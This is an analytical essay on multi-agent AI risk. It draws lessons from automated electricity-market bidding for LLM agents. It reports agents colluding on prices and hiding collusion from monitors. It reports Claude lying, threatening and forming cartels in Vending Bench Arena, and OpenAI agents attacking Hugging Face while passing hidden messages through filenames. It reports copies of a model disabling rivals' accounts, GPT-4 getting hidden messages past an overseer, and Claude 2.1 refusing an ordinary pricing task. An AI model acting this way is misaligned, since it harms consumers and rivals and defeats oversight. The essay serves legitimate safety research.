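The households have no batteries and offer all their spare power, so this market cannot show whether language-model agents would withhold energy. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) provides closer evidence because its agents choose quantities instead of prices. When they could produce several goods, they divided the market, each leaving part of it to the others. This is a form of restraint on output, but the experiment has no storage limits or changing costs, which make a battery's behaviour hard to interpret.

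### Whether an agent's reasoning reveals collusion

Fish and colleagues' experiment, which replaced agents' notes, shows that the text can influence the price an agent sets, but not that it fully or accurately explains why the agent chose that price. An agent that explains its bids in plain language may therefore not be easier to police than a neural network full of numbers.

Agents' written plans also depend heavily on what the agents see. When Bichler and colleagues' agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96–99% of their plans discussed the rival's behaviour, with phrases about avoiding price wars or restoring high prices, compared with 3–6% when they saw only summaries and no rival prices. A regulator searching for talk about competitors would mostly find the agents that had been shown competitors' prices. The paper also cites work in which reasoning models reached collusive prices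 without any visible sign of it in their reasoning.

Such a search would also produce false alarms. When Agrawal and colleagues' sellers could not send messages, they still showed some interest in cooperating, but they did not ask for more than US$90 after the first ten rounds. Monitoring can also change what agents write. One seller that knew about the monitoring planned to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

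Asking a model about its intentions is also unreliable. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not help a seller collude, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three trial runs because its pricing advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. Those runs had only one seller, so collusion was impossible and the model was refusing an ordinary pricing task.

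Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey language-model trading agents in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. They rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence and recommend recording the information the agent received, the exact model and settings, its stored notes and any messages from other agents. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

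With such records, an investigator could rerun an agent's decision without the rival's prices, much as a regulator could test shared bidding software. Because a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, the investigator would have to run the decision many times with and without those prices and compare the average bids. This comparison could show how the agent used its rival's prices, but a company can also use them to compete, so the investigator would still need to test how the agent responds when a rival undercuts it.

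## Which lessons carry over to capable AI agents

Researchers who study AI risk hope that automated bidders can show in advance what will happen when capable agents deal with one another in large numbers. Capable agents here are programs based on language models that can write software, negotiate in plain language and pursue a goal for hours without help. The argument from bidders to such agents has three premises:

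1. Certain conditions make automated bidders fail.
2. Capable agents will meet the same conditions in large numbers.
3. The safeguards of electricity markets will be weaker or missing where those agents work.

The evidence for the premise about bidders is uneven. It is strongest for reliance on common software, because one faulty update to a forecasting program misled the grid operator about 34 plants at once. Eschenbaum's evidence that shared software protects a provider's other customers also comes from a real market, but hidden costs could explain much of it. Unstable loops between price and response have appeared only in simulations. Economists still dispute whether retaliation sustains the high prices of simulated learners. The NEM combines automated bidding, published bids and two dominant software providers, yet its evening prices fell in 2025, so these conditions may make failures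 more likely but don't guarantee them.

That capable agents will meet these conditions is partly a forecast. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of interacting advanced agents as still rare. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would become almost ubiquitous. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) called it plausible that agents would come to interact with each other more often than people interact with each other or with agents.

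Some agents have already worked together without permission. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test and used filenames as a hidden message board. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. But those agents all belonged to one company, which makes them a poor match for rival bidders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, addresses the closer case of agents that deal with one another across organisational boundaries.

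Agents may also meet just some of the conditions. An assistant that books a holiday may deal with a hotel's agent only once, so neither can retaliate in a later deal, even if both run on the same model.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ, and the outcome could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate where they should compete, as in a market.

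Much of the trouble in electricity markets fits none of these categories. The classification leaves out problems that a single AI system could cause in much the same way, such as withholding by one owner and the bug in Synergy's battery software. The forecasting error falls under what Hammond and colleagues call risk factors, because many agents depended on a few suppliers. Shared software that protected all its customers' profits would be collusion. The simulated Belgian batteries come closest to conflict, because they wasted reserves, and the owners and the operator could in principle have avoided that cost and shared the saving.

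The distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion matters because greater capability may affect each differently. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with everyone else's.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports the hope that more capable agents will avoid some of these failures. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in each group shared a goal, but rival battery owners don't, so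 the electricity evidence mostly concerns the failures that greater ability is least likely to fix.

### Repeated contact and visible behaviour

Agents that set prices on an online marketplace would face conditions much like those in the NEM, because they would meet the same competitors every day and could read their listings. If seeing competitors' prices helps sellers keep their own high, margins should rise when all the main sellers of a product adopt agents, as German petrol margins did in towns with two stations. Margins should rise less on platforms that hide competitors' prices.

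Anthropic put between three and eight agents with identical costs in a simulated market of this kind. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one used a public board to match prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this matching collusion too, but identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge identical prices, so the matching alone is weak evidence of collusion.

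A language-model agent's training may affect its behaviour more than the market does. In Vending Bench Arena, where models run competing simulated businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A Q-learner learns to charge high prices from the market it trades in, so the market's rules predict its behaviour reasonably well. They predict a language-model agent's behaviour less well, because its developer can change that behaviour while the market stays the same.

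### Reliance on a few common models

A shared forecast makes battery offers vary more without changing their average, and a shared model could do the same to losses from agents' errors. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents to check invoices, and each agent has a 1% chance of missing a new kind of fraud. If the errors are independent, about ten companies lose money. If all the agents succeed or fail together, there is a 99% chance that no company loses money and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A bank or insurer would find 1,000 losses at once much harder to survive than ten.

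Hammond and colleagues expect a few models to power many agents, because the best ones are so expensive to train. Errors at unrelated companies should then cluster by model, especially after an update. The shared model would matter little if agents using it with different instructions and records made the same mistakes no more often than agents on different models.

Copies of an AI agent have behaved very similarly so far. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same game-building task, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, it asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. These agents had identical instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety in real use.

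Agents may also become less varied once they interact. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes agents that came to agree on one of two meaningless options with no reward for doing so. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups developed collective biases and shared names for things.

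Using different models can also make coordination harder. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while two copies of the model without this training failed in two. A regulator who requires diverse models to prevent correlated errors could therefore cause more miscoordination.

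Some decision theorists argue that copies of an agent should cooperate more easily, because each can reason that the other will make the same choice and that it therefore does better by cooperating. In a market, that reasoning would lead the copies to collude without communicating. But Anthropic's agents betrayed one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk to one another, and they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time.

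Eschenbaum's result depends on a battery software provider calculating its customers' bids, not only on those customers sharing a model. A company that sells access to a language model usually leaves customers to write their own instructions. The 30% share at which his effect appears therefore doesn't indicate how much concentration among model developers is safe.

### Fast reactions to a shared signal

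Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could switch between financial products so readily that they drain a bank of deposits. A rumour or a small cut in the bank's interest rate might reach a million assistants in the same minute. If the battery simulations are a good guide, withdrawals should bunch and overshoot, and some of the money should then flow back as other banks adjust their rates. The prediction is wrong if withdrawals bunch no more at banks whose customers use assistants than at other banks.

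Automated traders in the US stock market have amplified one another's reactions. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about US$4.1 billion. Its program was set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

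High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began selling, often to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in many real buyers. The fund's program responded by selling faster, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume rises from 20,000 to 40,000 a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the volume doubles its sales from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute.

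Within about 13 minutes, the program had sold some 35,000 contracts, and outstanding buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

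Researchers have described the fast traders' part in different ways. An early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the fast traders' reactions made the fall worse. The published version emphasises that how they traded didn't change as prices fell. It also finds that they and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sales. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the futures regulator, said there was "no one culprit". If the published version of *The Flash Crash* is right, programs that trade as they do every day can contribute to a crash when an unusually large order arrives.

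The fund's program had a crude flaw, since it ignored the price. A capable agent would probably notice that its own sales were pushing the price down, but it might still sell quickly if it expected other agents to sell first.

Language-model agents don't always react quickly, either. *When a town of AI agents cannot coordinate* (Neely, 2026) describes a simulated town of 100 agents in which a surge in tourism raised businesses' revenue. Instead of overshooting, wages barely moved and few menu prices changed. However, *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language models controlling cars on a simulated ring road produced a collective instability unlike those in classical traffic models. Researchers can't yet infer from the software's speed alone how quickly a group of agents will respond.

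### Goals that ignore effects on others

Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. This gives its user a little flexibility but harms the restaurants and other diners. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a similar problem when many assistants share online services that limit how many requests they accept.

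Anthropic tested something close to this by asking agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, which is more than 20,000 requests per job. Like the Belgian batteries, each agent had little reason to stop on its own.

Agents whose instructions mention only their own user should therefore keep overusing anything that costs that user nothing. Newer models would count against this prediction if they left room for others without a fee, a limit or an instruction to do so, and there are signs that some might. In GovSim, an older test in which groups of agents share resources such as fish or pasture, even the most advanced of 15 models avoided collapse only 54% of the time. More recently, Anthropic asked three copies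 of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote software that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out.

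Three agents on one project can find and message one another much more easily than thousands of strangers' assistants can. Users could also undo the progress, because they will copy selfish instructions if those earn more. Du's framework simulates this process. Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which each generation of agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined.

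### What electricity markets have that other settings lack

AEMO's dispatch program clears all the bids together and doesn't schedule any combination that it calculates would overload a line. Nobody does this for a million AI assistants moving savings between banks, so people may discover that the assistants' demands can't all be met only when something breaks. Congestion and overshooting are more likely without a central operator, but a central operator can also spread an error, as AEMO's program did with the faulty forecasts.

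Price caps limit the cost of a spike but do little to limit small, lasting mark-ups like those Eschenbaum measured. Most other markets have no cap, so extreme pricing errors can grow larger. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about US$24 million.

Evidence from electricity markets overstates what sellers can gain from collusion in most consumer markets, though not in markets for essentials such as urgent medical treatment, because electricity customers can hardly stop using power at 6 pm. Suppose a group of sellers with costs of $80 a unit raises its price from $100 to $120. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.05, as it is for hourly electricity prices in Germany, they lose about 1% of their sales and nearly double their profit. If it is −3, they lose about 60% of their sales and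 their profit falls by a fifth.

The evidence from automated electricity bidders probably understates how many things can go wrong with capable agents, because a bidder can change little more than prices and quantities. A capable agent can also sign contracts, sabotage a rival's computer or hide an agreement in an innocent-looking message. In one study that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. But when agents can't communicate, having fewer options makes coordination easier. Two programs that choose among 15 prices can settle on a high one more easily than two agents that must also match each other's quality, delivery times and warranties.

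Every plant in Australia's National Electricity Market has a registered participant that the regulator can hold responsible. Hammond and colleagues consider the rules on liability for AI agents underdeveloped, and Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. These gaps weaken enforcement, which makes most failures harder to stop. The lack of reputation also makes tacit collusion harder, because sellers can't punish a rival they don't recognise. Alberta's generators allegedly had to mark their anonymous offers so that rivals could recognise them. Giving every agent a permanent public identity would help investigators, but it could also help a cartel.

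Developers of language-model agents can copy an agent and test it before release, whereas energy regulators can't normally run a provider's bidding software. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such an agent, given the same prompt, behaves the same in a test as in a population, which isn't always true of people. Developers would still have to test agents in groups, because the network determines what information reaches each one. They rarely do so, and Anderson found only two examples of group tests in the reports that developers publish with new models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of Opus 5.

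### Whether abler agents could behave better

Simple bidders may fail partly because they lack abilities that more capable agents have. A Q-learner has no concept of law and can't ask its rivals what they need. A language model has been trained on text about cartels, and an agent built on one can explain its plans and agree to a compromise. Hammond and colleagues think AI systems could help resolve conflicts by proposing solutions that people overlook, mediating between the parties and monitoring agreements. Agents might also let others inspect their code, which could make their promises more credible than a person's.

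In an electricity market, such agents could announce when they planned to charge their batteries, so that they didn't all choose the same cheap hour. But the same announcements would let their owners agree to hold back power in the evening. An agent would have to recognise which kind of cooperation is welcome, and training that improves one kind of behaviour can damage another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to one another during the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic partly blamed Claude's cartels on training it to resist hostile agents.

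Obeying competition law may be a more achievable goal, because a developer can train every copy of a model at once. The change in Opus 4.8 shows that this kind of correction can work, at least in a simulation. But Australian law may not prohibit tacit collusion, so an agent that obeys the law could refuse every invitation to fix prices and still follow each of its rivals' price increases.

Anthropic concludes that good coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, similarly argues that safety will depend on the world that agents share. Researchers could test the hopeful view by putting the same models in both a shared fishery and a market. If it is right, newer models should leave more fish in the lake and also undercut one another more often. If they conserve the fish but keep prices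 high, they have become better at cooperating but not at recognising when not to cooperate.
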